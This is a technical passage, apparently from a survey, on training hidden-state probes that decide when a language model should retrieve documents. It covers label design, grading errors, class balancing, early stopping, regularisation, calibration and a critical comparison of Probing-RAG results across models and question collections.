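Some researchers use the benefit itself as the training target. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* defines it as

gain = log[(Q₁ + ε) / (Q₀ + ε)],

where Q₁ is the quality of the answer with retrieved text, Q₀ is the quality without it, and ε is a tiny constant, 10⁻¹², that prevents division by zero. If quality were simply 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the gain could only be 27.6, 0 or −27.6, which is the same three-way label on another scale. The paper uses finer scores instead, such as the similarity in meaning between the answer and the reference. A rise in quality from 0.4 to 0.8 is then a gain of 0.69. So is a rise from 0.05 to 0.1, although both of those answers are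 probably wrong.

The training set has 24,000 questions for each of three collections, and every question needs two answers. More than 30% of the HotpotQA questions had a negative gain, but that figure includes slight drops in similarity, so it isn't the share of right answers lost.

On Natural Questions, with GPT-4o as the judge, Falcon3-10B's answers averaged 0.477 when the model always used the retrieved text and up to 0.501 when the resulting predictor chose between the two answers. Perfect choices would have averaged 0.558. The paper does not compare this predictor with one trained on correctness labels, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the choice of label.

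*Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) uses benefit labels in a system that predicts, 8 to 16 tokens ahead, that the model will become uncertain, so that a search can run while the model is still writing. For each training question, Zhang and Pei compare the grade with retrieval to the grade without it. They then label the points in the answer where the model's uncertainty passed a threshold as positive if retrieval raised the grade and negative if it lowered it.

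This leaves out questions where retrieval made no difference, 65 of the 100 in the invented example. These include all the wasted searches, so the predictor isn't directly trained to avoid them. Each label also applies to the whole answer, so if a biography has three uncertain dates and a search corrects only one, all three get the same label.

Another drawback of benefit labels is that, unlike correctness labels, they depend on the search engine. In *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, leaving out the retrieved text was the better choice for Falcon3-10B on 52.0% of Natural Questions with BM25, but on only 39.9% with E5, which matches passages by meaning. Changing only the search engine therefore changed the right decision on at least 12% of the questions.

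A probe that runs before the search also has to predict a benefit that depends on documents that have not been retrieved yet. Simple statistics about the words in a question, such as how rare they are, had almost no correlation with that benefit. Hidden states computed without the retrieved text might do better, but the paper did not test them.

A designer who follows the Probing-RAG procedure can try both labels without running the model again. The procedure already produces two graded answers to each question, and comparing them gives a benefit label.

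### When the same question gets different labels

A label based on a single attempt at a question can be misleading, and how much this matters depends on what the probe reads. In Probing-RAG, the probe reads hidden states from a draft answer, and the label records whether that same draft was right. In Probe&Prefill, the probe reads the prompt's hidden states, which are the same on every attempt. Sun and colleagues label each prompt from one attempt, so another attempt could have given the same input the opposite label.

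Their benchmark has easy, medium and hard tasks, and the medium ones are those that most models sometimes solve and sometimes fail. For all six models, the probe's AUROC was lowest on the medium tasks, between 0.83 and 0.91. Unstable labels may partly explain this, although borderline cases would be harder to classify even with perfect labels.

The rule that Cheng and colleagues use, under which a question needs no help only if all ten unaided attempts are correct, is stricter than it sounds. If each attempt has an independent chance r of being right, the chance of ten right answers is r¹⁰:

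| Chance of a right answer on each attempt | Chance of the label "needs help", one attempt | Chance of the label "needs help", ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 10% |
| 95% | 5% | 40% |
| 90% | 10% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% |

Ten attempts make the label much more stable for a question that the model gets right half the time, but less stable for one that it gets right 95% of the time. Averaged over four models, the share of TruthfulQA questions that counted as needing help rose from 22.5% with five attempts to 28.2% with ten and 31.4% with fifteen. The number of attempts can also change which model appears to need more help. With five attempts, Llama-3.2-3B needed help on 20.0% of the questions and Qwen3-8B on 22.6%, but with fifteen the figures were 33.3% and 27.1%. Changing the amount of randomness had much less effect.

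The strict rule suits a service in which an occasional error is unacceptable, but not the threshold formula given earlier, where p is the chance that the next unaided answer is wrong. If the model gets a question right 90% of the time, p is 10%, but a probe trained on the strict labels should give a score near 65%. Using this score as p would make the system search far too often. Instead, the label can be the share of right answers, as Kadavath and colleagues did with 30 attempts per question. Logistic regression can learn from a label of 0.9 as easily as from a 0 or a 1.

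### Grading errors

The grade usually comes from comparing the model's answer with a reference answer, and small differences in wording can change it. For one TriviaQA or Natural Questions item, about which of the armed services Leslie Nielsen trained in during the Second World War, the reference answer is "Royal Canadian", which is incomplete. Baek and colleagues report that Probing-RAG answered "Royal Canadian Air Force" and failed the exact-match test, but got full marks on a looser test.

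The choice of test can change many labels. On 2WikiMultihopQA, 22.6% of Gemma-2B's unaided answers were correct by exact match and 43.0% by the looser test. So 77% of the questions would be labeled as needing help under exact match, and 57% under the looser test.

Looser grading also makes mistakes. A grader that only checks whether the reference appears somewhere in the reply can pass a reply that lists several candidates. The reference list can also be too generous. For the question about Ezzard Charles's sport, the accepted answers include "Corner men" as well as "Boxing". References also go out of date. The expected answer to the question about the "new" *My Hero Academia* film is a date in 2018, so a model that gives the correct date for a later film is labeled as needing help.

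Benefit labels are more exposed to these errors because each relies on two grades. If a grader errs independently on 5% of answers, nearly 10% of pairs contain at least one mistake. The mistakes can also favour one side, because retrieval affects an answer's style as well as its content. DRAGIN, which made more than five searches per question in the same tests, tended to write one short sentence before its answer. On average, it scored higher than the unaided model by exact match (22.4% against 19.0%) but lower by the looser test (25.1% against 29.2%). A benefit label based on exact match, like Zhang and Pei's, may therefore count retrieval as helpful because it made the answer shorter.

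Another language model can do the grading and recognise different wordings of the same answer, but it takes more computation and has its own biases. Scores for meaning that need less computation do not always agree. In *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, BM25 passages raised the average quality of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to Natural Questions from 0.795 to 0.803 when answers were scored by similarity to the reference, but lowered it from 0.439 to 0.329 when they were scored by whether the reference logically implied them. The two scores also disagreed about TriviaQA. Before training the probe, the designer should read a sample of the graded answers, especially those on which two graders differ.

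### Balancing right and wrong answers

Equal numbers of right and wrong answers, as in the Probing-RAG set, prevent a probe from doing well in training by always predicting success. Discarding the surplus is simple but loses data. If a model answers a quarter of 10,000 questions correctly, only 5,000 examples remain. Giving the rarer kind of answer more weight in training has a similar effect and keeps all the data.

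Balancing also changes what the score means. A probe trained on equal numbers behaves as if half of all questions needed help. If the real share is π, the corrected score is

p = σ(z + ln[π / (1 − π)]),

where z is the probe's output before the sigmoid function. Suppose the probe gives a question a score of 0.80, but only 10% of real questions need help. The correction subtracts 2.2 from z, and the score falls to 0.31. Without the correction, a system with a cut-off of 50% would search for this question when it should not, and AUROC would not reveal the problem.

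It is safer to balance right and wrong answers within each collection, and separately for answers given with and without documents, than to balance only the totals. Even with equal totals, if most of the right answers came from TriviaQA and most of the wrong ones from HotpotQA, a probe could score well by recognising the style of each collection.

The test data should keep their natural proportions, as they do in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). That paper studies a different question, whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a direct attempt makes the direct answer right. Copying worked for only 17% of the states from Llama-3.1-8B, so the study trained its probes on balanced data and scored them by AUROC. It also kept all the states from one question together, in either the training data or the test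 data. Probing-RAG's data should be split the same way, because each question produces two closely related examples.

### How many examples are enough

A probe can work with surprisingly few examples. Baek and colleagues retrained theirs on smaller sets and measured the accuracy of the whole system with Gemma-2B:

| Training examples | Collections used in training | Other collections | All five |
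|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.3% | 25.8% | 34.5% |
| 6,515 | 40.7% | 26.4% | 34.9% |
| 13,030 | 41.3% | 25.4% | 34.9% |
| 26,060 | 42.2% | 26.2% | 35.8% |

Training the probe on 26 times as many examples raised its overall accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. With 2,500 test questions, each overall figure has a standard error of about one point, so the gain is uncertain. Accuracy rose steadily on the three collections that supplied the training questions but showed no trend on the other two. More examples of the same kind may teach the probe more about those collections without helping it elsewhere.

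Sun and colleagues ran a similar test of the probe alone, on their 2,250 test tasks:

| Training examples | AUROC, lowest to highest of six models |
|---|---|
| 90 | 0.81–0.89 |
| 225 | 0.87–0.93 |
| 450 | 0.88–0.94 |
| 675 | 0.89–0.95 |
| 900 | 0.89–0.96 |

Increasing the training set from 90 to 225 examples raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.08, but increasing it from 450 to 900 raised AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02.

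These results may be too optimistic for ordinary questions, because many of the tasks are clearly either easy or impossible without a tool. The same paper also reports probes for Qwen3-4B trained on half of the questions from each of six ordinary question sets (250 examples for five of them). AUROC ranged from 0.84 on TriviaQA to 0.64 on MuSiQue. The probe from the original benchmark did better on MuSiQue, reaching 0.70 without any new training.

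The reason may be a shortage of right answers. When told not to use tools, the model answered only 8.8% of the MuSiQue test questions correctly, so 250 training questions would yield about 22 right answers. The size of the smaller class is therefore a better guide than the total to whether there is enough data. For a linear probe, a few hundred examples of each class, taken from questions the service receives, seem a sensible start. The designer can then plot performance against the number of examples and stop collecting when the curve flattens.

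### New model, new labels

The hidden state and the label in each training pair must come from the same model. Hidden states from different models may have different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the same position in the vector may not carry the same information. Labels also differ between models. On the 4,000 arithmetic problems that Cheng and colleagues used, the ten-attempt rule marked 14.4% as needing help for Qwen3-8B and 52.1% for Llama-3.2-3B, so at least 1,500 problems must have different labels for these two models. On TruthfulQA, the shares were much closer, between 26% and 31% for all four models, but the models failed on different questions.

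Generic difficulty labels work less well than labels from the model's own results. Sun and colleagues trained one probe on Qwen3-4B's successes and failures and another on whether the benchmark classed a task as easy or hard. At a similar number of tool calls, about 0.46 per task, the system answered 84.8% of the tasks correctly with the first probe and 82.2% with the second. The comparison somewhat favours the first probe, because the second had 600 training examples instead of 900 and none from the medium tasks.

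Further training of the language model can add or remove facts and shift its hidden states, so the probe's old weights may no longer fit and its old labels may be wrong. This is easy to overlook because the old probe will still return a score for every question as long as the vectors have the same length. Labels can also become outdated while the model stays the same. For example, when a football club changes its coach, an answer that was correctly labelled as right last year becomes wrong.

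Remaking the labels for a small set does not take very long. At 5 to 50 milliseconds per token, writing 1,000 answers of 60 tokens one after another takes 5 to 50 minutes. Ten attempts at each question take about one to eight hours, or less on a server that handles many questions at once.

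## When should training stop, and how is overfitting avoided?

Training changes a probe's weights in many small steps so that its scores match the need labels more closely. In the early steps, the probe mostly learns patterns that also hold for new questions. Later, it increasingly fits accidents of the training set, such as a lucky guess labeled "right". This is overfitting, and it can make the probe worse on new questions while its training results still improve. Early stopping means ending training, or choosing a saved copy of the probe (a checkpoint), at the point where performance on held-out data is best.

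### The Probing-RAG recipe

Baek and colleagues trained their probes with AdamW, a common algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight and shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. They set the learning rate, which scales the steps, to 0.001. Each step used a batch of 12 examples, so an epoch, or one pass through the 26,060 training examples, took about 2,172 steps. They also used dropout, which sets a random 10% of the numbers inside the probe to zero at each step so that the probe can't rely too heavily on any one of them.

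The researchers trained for two epochs. The first was a warm-up, and from the second they kept the checkpoint with the highest classification accuracy. "Warm-up" often means gradually raising the learning rate, but their settings include only a gradual decrease, so here it probably means that they did not consider checkpoints from the first epoch.

Baek and colleagues list a learning-rate decay factor of 0.995 but don't specify whether it applies once per epoch or once per step. If it applies per epoch, the learning rate falls from 0.001 to 0.000995 for the second epoch, which makes almost no difference. If it applies per step, the learning rate halves every 138 steps and is about 0.00000002 by the end of the first epoch. The second epoch would then barely change the weights, so its checkpoints would be practically identical and it would hardly matter which one early stopping selected.

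The paper names PyTorch's *ExponentialLR* schedule, which decays the learning rate every epoch, according to PyTorch's documentation. This favours the first reading, although a program can also trigger the decay after each step. The official publication page of Baek and colleagues links to the paper but not to any code that would settle the question. Anyone repeating the work could keep the learning rate at 0.001.

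Baek and colleagues report no run without early stopping, so its benefit in Probing-RAG is unknown. It may be small, because the probe trains on each example only twice. Comparing the chosen checkpoint with the last one on questions not used for training or selection would measure the benefit with little extra compute.

### A linear probe can fit any labels

The risk of overfitting depends on how many weights the probe has for each training example. Hidden states in Gemma-2B have 2,048 numbers, so a linear probe on one layer has 2,048 weights plus b. Given 1,000 examples, it can almost always classify every one correctly, even if the labels are random. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) includes a short proof. Each example gives one equation, and if no hidden state is a weighted sum of the others,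 some set of weights satisfies all the equations.

Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 what happens with more examples. For n examples and d adjustable numbers, the share of all possible labellings that a flat boundary can fit is 100% when n is at most d. Beyond that, a set of New York University notes, *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives this approximation for large numbers:

share ≈ ½ · [1 + erf(d · √(2/n) − √(n/2))],

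where erf is a standard S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. For d = 2,049, the formula gives:

| Training examples | Share of labellings that a linear probe can fit |
|---|---|
| 2,049 or fewer | 100% |
| 4,000 | 94% |
| 4,098 | 50% |
| 4,200 | 6% |
| 26,060 | practically 0% |

A linear probe abruptly loses the ability to memorise arbitrary labels at about two training examples per adjustable number. A linear probe on one layer of Gemma-2B could not memorise them for the full Probing-RAG training set, but it could for the 1,000-example version. The actual Probing-RAG probes are not linear, and Baek and colleagues put their size at 5 MB. At four bytes per number, that is over a million weights, far more than the number of training examples, so memorisation remains possible.

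Probe&Prefill has a much higher risk of overfitting. For Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model Sun and colleagues tested, joining all 29 layers gives 59,392 inputs, and the training set has only 900 tasks. Perfect accuracy on those tasks would therefore not show that the hidden states contain anything useful, and only held-out tasks can show that. A simple check is to shuffle the training labels and train again. Training accuracy will still be perfect, but AUROC on held-out tasks should fall to about 0.5.

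### Growing weights and false confidence

When a linear probe can fit every label, logistic regression without a penalty has no natural end point. The loss for one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, which equals

loss = ln(1 + e^(−m)),

where m is the probe's score before the sigmoid function, counted as positive if it favours the correct label. Once m is positive for every training example, doubling all the weights doubles every m and reduces every loss. Doubling them again reduces the losses further. They never reach zero, so training keeps enlarging the weights for as long as it runs.

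The hidden state in the first worked example had a score of 1.5 before the sigmoid, which gives a probability of 0.82. Doubling the weights and b raises the probability to 0.95, and quadrupling them raises it to 0.998, although this adds no information about the question. The ranking of questions stays the same, so AUROC does not change. The decisions at a cut-off of 50% also stay the same.

Decisions at any other cut-off do change. Suppose the original probabilities were accurate and searching is worthwhile whenever the model has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. After the weights have quadrupled, only questions with an original probability above 0.41 exceed the 0.2 threshold. The system then skips worthwhile searches on questions where the model has a 20% to 41% chance of being wrong. In Probing-RAG, a fourfold increase in the logits would give θ = 1 the effect that θ = 0.25 had before.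 A threshold that suits one checkpoint may therefore be wrong for another from the same training run.

Real training also changes the direction of the weights, which can harm the ranking. Wu and colleagues tracked the loss and error rate on new data during training in a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 dimensions, close to the size of a small probe's training problem. Both were low at a suitable stopping point and rose once the classifier began to fit all the training labels.

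They also proved that, when the labels are noisy and there are at least as many dimensions as examples, the average loss on new data grows without limit if training never stops. With a well-chosen stopping point, the probabilities approach the true ones as the training set grows. The proof assumes that inputs are normally distributed and labels follow a logistic formula, which may not hold for real hidden states and need labels. Its stopping point also depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so finding a good stopping point takes held-out data.

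### Correcting the probabilities

A probe is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that the model gets about 80% of the questions with a score of 0.8 wrong. Early stopping helps with calibration but does not guarantee it. After training, the designer can fit two more numbers, a and c, on held-out examples:

p = σ(a · z + c),

where z is the probe's original score before the sigmoid. An a below 1 corrects overconfidence, and c corrects a general tendency to predict too many or too few errors. Fitting only two numbers carries little risk of overfitting, even with a few hundred examples. But if a is positive, the correction leaves the ranking unchanged, so it can't repair a probe that has learned the wrong direction.

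The temperature in Probe&Prefill is a special case, with a = 1/T and c = 0. Sun and colleagues compared temperatures of 1, 2 and 3 and preferred 2 for its balance of accuracy and control over tool calls. They did not fit the temperature to observed error rates, so the resulting scores may not be accurate probabilities.

To check calibration, the designer can sort held-out questions into groups by score and compare each group's average score with its actual error rate. This needs a fair amount of data, because in a group of 50 questions with a true error rate of 80%, the observed rate will often be anywhere from 69% to 91%.

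### Stopping early or penalising large weights

The usual alternative to early stopping is an L2 penalty, which adds a cost for large weights to the training loss:

average loss + (λ/2) · (w₁² + w₂² + …).

A larger λ keeps the weights smaller. With any λ above zero, there is a single best set of weights, and training can run until it reaches them.

Stopping early and penalizing large weights have similar effects because training normally starts with weights at or near zero, and a limited number of steps can move them only so far. With learning rate η, stopping after t steps acts roughly like a penalty of λ = 1/(ηt), so halving the number of steps doubles the equivalent penalty.

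Least-squares regression, which minimises squared errors instead of the logistic loss, shows what the two methods have in common. Let s measure how much the inputs vary along some direction. With very small steps, early stopping moves the weight for that direction a fraction 1 − e^(−s·ηt) of the way from zero to its final value. A penalty moves it a fraction s/(s + λ). For ηt = 10 and λ = 0.1, the fractions are:

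| Variation s | Early stopping | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 9% |

Both methods learn almost fully from directions in which the inputs vary a lot, and learn little from those in which the inputs vary only slightly. Directions with little variation need very large weights to affect the score, which makes them easy to use for memorising individual examples.

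Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, proved that for least squares the expected error with early stopping is at most 1.69 times the error with the matching penalty. The known guarantees for logistic regression are looser. Wu and colleagues showed that the early-stopped and penalised weights point in directions at most 45 degrees apart, and that the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, showed that the penalised loss of the early-stopped weights lies between the lowest possible value with one penalty and the lowest possible value with a penalty four times as strong.

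These results assume plain gradient descent and a loss with no spurious local minima, as in a linear probe. Probing-RAG uses AdamW and a probe with a hidden layer, so the comparison is only a helpful analogy for that system.

There is usually little reason to tune both early stopping and the penalty. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) found that stopping early helped when the penalty was too weak but not when it was at its best value. The penalty is more convenient for a linear probe, since the result doesn't depend on the learning rate or how often the designer saves a checkpoint.

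Sun and colleagues used a penalty in Probe&Prefill and tried six strengths. The figures are AUROC on the 2,250 test tasks:

| Penalty λ | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.863 | 0.936 | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.915 |
| 10 | 0.873 | 0.940 | 0.951 | 0.940 | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| 100 | 0.882 | 0.944 | 0.952 | 0.944 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
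| 1,000 | 0.892 | 0.949 | 0.955 | 0.948 | 0.928 | 0.929 |
| 10,000 | 0.894 | 0.948 | 0.957 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.936 |
| 100,000 | 0.879 | 0.935 | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0.905 | 0.934 |

The best penalty beat the weakest by 0.010 to 0.031 AUROC, about as much as the probes gained from doubling the training set from 450 to 900 tasks. Even with λ = 1, every probe ranked new tasks well, so overfitting did limited damage to AUROC. It could have harmed calibration more, which AUROC doesn't measure.

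The values of λ are so large because the software sums the losses of all 900 tasks instead of averaging them. With averaging, the equivalent of 10,000 would be about 11. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 throughout the paper and do not explain how they chose it. If they chose it from these test results, the reported AUROC is slightly too high, but this hardly matters because neighbouring penalties give almost the same AUROC.

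### Which questions to hold out

Choosing a checkpoint or a penalty requires a validation set, and measuring the finished probe requires a separate test set. The best of many settings wins partly by luck, so its score on the questions used to choose it is too high. All versions of one question should go in the same set, as with the paired answers in Probing-RAG.

Baek and colleagues seem to have used the same 500 examples to choose checkpoints and to test the probes. They call these examples validation data when they explain how they built the dataset, and test data when they plot the probe's scores. The accuracy of about 70% that they report for most probes may therefore have been measured on the examples used to choose the checkpoints. The accuracy of the whole Probing-RAG system should not have this problem, because it was measured on the question collections' own test sets.

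### Which measure to watch

Probing-RAG uses balanced data, so accuracy is a reasonable measure for choosing its checkpoint. AUROC is safer for a model that rarely fails, but neither measure detects overconfidence.

The average loss on held-out data penalizes overconfidence. Suppose two probes are each right 70% of the time. One always gives its prediction a probability of 70%, and its average loss is 0.61. The other always gives 95%, and its average loss is 0.93, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by answering 50% every time. Loss is the better guide to when to stop training if the system relies on the probabilities themselves, but AUROC is enough if the designer plans to recalibrate the scores and tune the threshold afterwards.

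The accuracy and cost of the whole system matter most. Baek and colleagues compared Probing-RAG at several thresholds and with different numbers of probes, and found a correlation of 0.93 between the probe's accuracy and the system's average accuracy. This is only weak support for using the probe's accuracy as a substitute, because the system's average accuracy varied by only about two percentage points across those settings, and the comparison did not vary the stopping point of training.

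### How much a validation score can be trusted

With n validation examples and an accuracy of a, the 95% margin of error is about

±1.96 · √(a · (1 − a) / n).

At an accuracy of 70%, this gives:

| Validation examples | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9 points |
| 500 | ±4 points |
| 2,000 | ±2 points |
| 8,000 | ±1 point |

With 500 examples, as in Probing-RAG, a measured accuracy of 70% is compatible with a true accuracy from 66% to 74%. A difference of a point or two between probes at different layers is therefore weak evidence that one layer is better.

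Comparing two checkpoints on the same examples is somewhat more precise, because only the examples on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose they disagree on 50 of the 500, with the first right on 28 and the second on 22. The first is then 1.2 points more accurate overall, but two equally good checkpoints would differ by at least that much about half the time.

Trying more checkpoints inflates the best one's score further. If 20 checkpoints all had a true accuracy of 70% and made independent errors, the best would score about 74% on average. Neighbouring checkpoints make many of the same errors, so the inflation is smaller in practice, but the best score is still too high.

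A designer should therefore not stop at the first small drop in the validation score. A common rule is to stop after several checks in a row without improvement. Another is to take the earliest checkpoint that scores within one standard error of the best. With 500 examples, one standard error is about two points. Retraining from different random starting weights shows whether the choice of checkpoint or layer is stable.

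### Nested cross-validation

Setting aside two groups of questions is expensive when the designer has only a few hundred. Nested cross-validation uses every question for both training and testing, but never for both in the same probe. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used it to test whether a model's own hidden states predict its errors better than another model's do. With ten parts, the procedure works as follows:

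1. Divide the questions into ten parts with similar shares of right and wrong answers, and set one part aside.
2. Divide the other nine parts again, and use these smaller splits to choose the penalty.
3. Train a probe with that penalty on all nine parts, and score the part set aside.
4. Repeat until each of the ten parts has had its turn.

Each question is then scored by a probe whose training and penalty selection did not use that question. If the inner step also uses ten parts and tries six penalties, the procedure requires training 610 probes. That is practical for linear probes, which take seconds each to train, but less practical for larger ones.

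Ashuach and colleagues computed AUROC from the scores of all ten probes together. This assumes that the probes score questions on the same scale. If some give more extreme scores than others, the combined ranking is less accurate. They also averaged AUROC over several layers instead of reporting the best one, which avoids selecting a layer that did well by chance.

They compared probes by testing whether the differences were consistent across the ten parts, and corrected for the number of comparisons. Such tests still tend to make differences look more certain than they are, because any two of the ten training sets share eight-ninths of their questions and so are far from independent.

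### Familiar validation data

None of these methods protects against a change in the kind of question the probe receives. Testing on held-out TriviaQA questions can show whether a probe has memorised individual questions, but not whether it has learned patterns common across the dataset. If long questions in the training collections are usually hard for the model, a probe that relies on length will also do well in validation. Early stopping may even favour the checkpoint that relies most on length. The probe could then fail on a service whose users write long but easy questions.

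A better test leaves out an entire collection. Three collections supplied the Probing-RAG training data, so the designer could train on two, record the number of steps that works best on the third, and repeat with each of the others left out. The final probe would train on all three for about the average of those numbers. Sun and colleagues ran a related check, training on three of the five task types in each category and testing on all five, but most of the test tasks were still of types seen in training.

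Three collections are a small sample of the questions people might ask, so a probe that passes this test can still fail on other kinds of questions. For a particular service, a few hundred labelled questions from its own users make a better validation set than thousands from public collections.

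## How much do these probes improve retrieval?

A probe has to beat two simpler policies: never searching, and searching once for every question. It can do so by leading to more correct answers, fewer searches, or both.

Baek and colleagues tested Probing-RAG on 500 questions from each of five collections. The probe's training data came from three of them (HotpotQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA), while MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA were new to it. Every system searched the same documents with BM25 and saw the same four solved examples. With Gemma-2B, the averages over the five collections were:

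| System | Right answers, looser test | Right answers, exact match | Searches for 2,500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 29.2% | 19.0% | 0 |
| Search once | 27.4% | 14.0% | 2,500 |
| Ask the model whether to search | 23.7% | 20.2% | 2,345 |
| FLARE | 21.3% | 11.8% | 5,317 |
| DRAGIN | 25.1% | 22.4% | 13,570 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 26.8% | 14.0% | 3,068 |
| Probing-RAG | 35.8% | 22.8% | 1,988 |

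By the looser test, Probing-RAG scored 6.6 points higher than never searching and 8.4 points higher than searching once. Gaps that large on 2,500 questions are unlikely to be due to chance. By exact match, it led DRAGIN by only 0.4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

Probing-RAG made far fewer searches than FLARE or DRAGIN, but only 20% fewer than a system that searches once per question. It skipped the search for 57% of questions but searched several times for 22%, averaging about 2.7 searches for each of those. It also wrote a first draft for every question and a new answer after every search. That makes about 4,490 answers for 2,500 questions, 80% more than searching once would require, although the drafts take less compute because their prompts contain no passages.

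The probes were right about 70% of the time on balanced data, and they made many mistakes on the real questions. They accepted the unaided draft for 57.5% of the questions, but only 29.2% of Gemma-2B's unaided answers were correct. Even if they accepted every correct draft, about half of the drafts they accepted were wrong. Baek and colleagues take that acceptance rate as a sign that the model answers these questions successfully without retrieval, but their own accuracy figures contradict this.

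Balanced training probably explains part of this. Half the answers in the probes' training data were wrong, compared with about 71% of the unaided answers in the test. The correction for balanced data described earlier would add about 0.9 to each probe's score in favour of searching. The threshold results support this explanation, since average accuracy rose from 34.2% at θ = −2 to 36.2% at θ = 2, the highest value tested. The paper gives no search counts for these settings, so we don't know how many more searches the extra accuracy required.

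### Which part of the system produces the gain?

Baek and colleagues also measured how often each system preserved answers that Gemma-2B could give unaided. They call this consistency:

| Collection | Search once | FLARE | DRAGIN | Adaptive-RAG | Probing-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 73.8% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 83.0% | 90.6% |
| Natural Questions | 76.0% | 76.4% | 75.0% | 76.6% | 92.6% |
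| TriviaQA | 82.0% | 83.8% | 81.8% | 86.0% | 91.0% |
| MuSiQue | 70.4% | 68.8% | 77.8% | 74.6% | 96.4% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 85.0% | 72.8% | 69.8% | 93.2% | 96.6% |

A single search spoiled between 15% and 30% of these answers, while Probing-RAG spoiled between 3% and 9%. A system that never searched would spoil none of them and score 100%, so a high score can reflect searching rarely as well as choosing well when to search.

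The consistency figures also allow a rough check on where the extra right answers come from. Imagine a perfect judge that sees the unaided answer and the answer after one search, and picks a right one whenever there is one. If A is the unaided accuracy, S the accuracy after one search, and r the consistency of searching once, the judge's accuracy is

S + (1 − r) · A.

For HotpotQA this gives 28.2 + 0.262 × 28.0, or 35.5%. The results for all five collections are:

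| | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 35.5% | 31.9% | 47.0% | 7.2% | 44.9% |
| Probing-RAG | 39.4% | 35.0% | 52.2% | 8.8% | 43.6% |

Probing-RAG beat the perfect judge on four of the five collections. Choosing when to search can't produce that result alone, so some of the gain must come from how Probing-RAG searches. It puts the draft answer into its query and can search several times, while the search-once system does neither. Baek and colleagues did not run the same search procedure without the probe, so their results don't show how much of the 6.6-point gain comes from the probe.

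One weakness of the calculation is that the consistency figures probably come from separate samples of questions that the model could answer. They look like shares of 500 questions per collection, but Gemma-2B answered only 24 of the 500 MuSiQue test questions correctly unaided.

### Stronger models and unfamiliar questions

Gemma-2B makes poor use of retrieved text, so a probe can help it a lot by preventing harmful retrieval. Mistral-7B uses retrieved text better. One search raised its average from 24.4% to 32.4%, and Probing-RAG raised it to 34.7%, a lead of 2.3 points. If the two systems' grades differed on a quarter of the questions, the standard error of that lead would be about one point. The lead is probably real, but much smaller than with Gemma-2B.

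Wei and colleagues reran Probing-RAG on Gemma2-9B, a larger and newer model, as a comparison for Skill-RAG. Probing-RAG averaged 42.4%, compared with 40.0% for never searching. The paper reports an average of 41.5% for searching once, but the five results it lists for searching once average 40.3%, so Probing-RAG's lead over that method is either 0.9 or 2.1 points.

Separating the collections that supplied training data from the other two shows a clearer pattern. These averages combine the results of both papers:

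| Model | Collections | Never search | Search once | Probing-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Familiar | 32.7% | 31.0% | 42.2% |
| Gemma-2B | Unfamiliar | 23.9% | 22.1% | 26.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Familiar | 28.5% | 40.1% | 43.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Unfamiliar | 18.1% | 20.8% | 21.6% |
| Gemma2-9B | Familiar | 48.5% | 47.5% | 53.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | Unfamiliar | 27.2% | 29.5% | 26.4% |

With every model, Probing-RAG's advantage over the better simple policy was smaller on unfamiliar collections, and with Gemma2-9B it became a loss. Both unfamiliar collections consist of multi-step questions, so their difficulty may explain some of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because Probing-RAG did well with all three models on HotpotQA, which also has multi-step questions.

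The worst result was on 2WikiMultihopQA, where Probing-RAG with Gemma2-9B scored 38.9%. Never searching scored 44.5%, and searching once scored 43.8%. Choosing between those two answers at random would score somewhere in between. Probing-RAG did worse, so either its probe chose the worse option more often than random choice would, or its repeated searches lowered the score.

The Skill-RAG results support the second explanation. Skill-RAG also uses hidden-state probes but changes what happens after a failed search. It scored 52.5% on the same questions and 20.0% on MuSiQue, where Probing-RAG scored 13.9% and a single search scored 15.2%. On the familiar collections, where Probing-RAG already worked well, Skill-RAG added at most 1.4 points. Its overall average was 46.8%. By exact match, however, DRAGIN beat both, scoring 32.7% against 31.0% for Skill-RAG and 30.1% for Probing-RAG.

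This is a single rerun on one model, by researchers with a rival method and little reason to tune Probing-RAG carefully. Wei and colleagues report neither its threshold nor its number of searches. They trained the probes on 3,000 examples instead of 26,060, but this probably mattered little, since Baek and colleagues lost only about a point when they trained on 1,000. The rerun shows that the large gain with Gemma-2B does not always carry over to other models. It doesn't show that probes stop helping as models improve, because on familiar questions they helped Gemma2-9B more than Mistral-7B.

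### Recognising what the model knows

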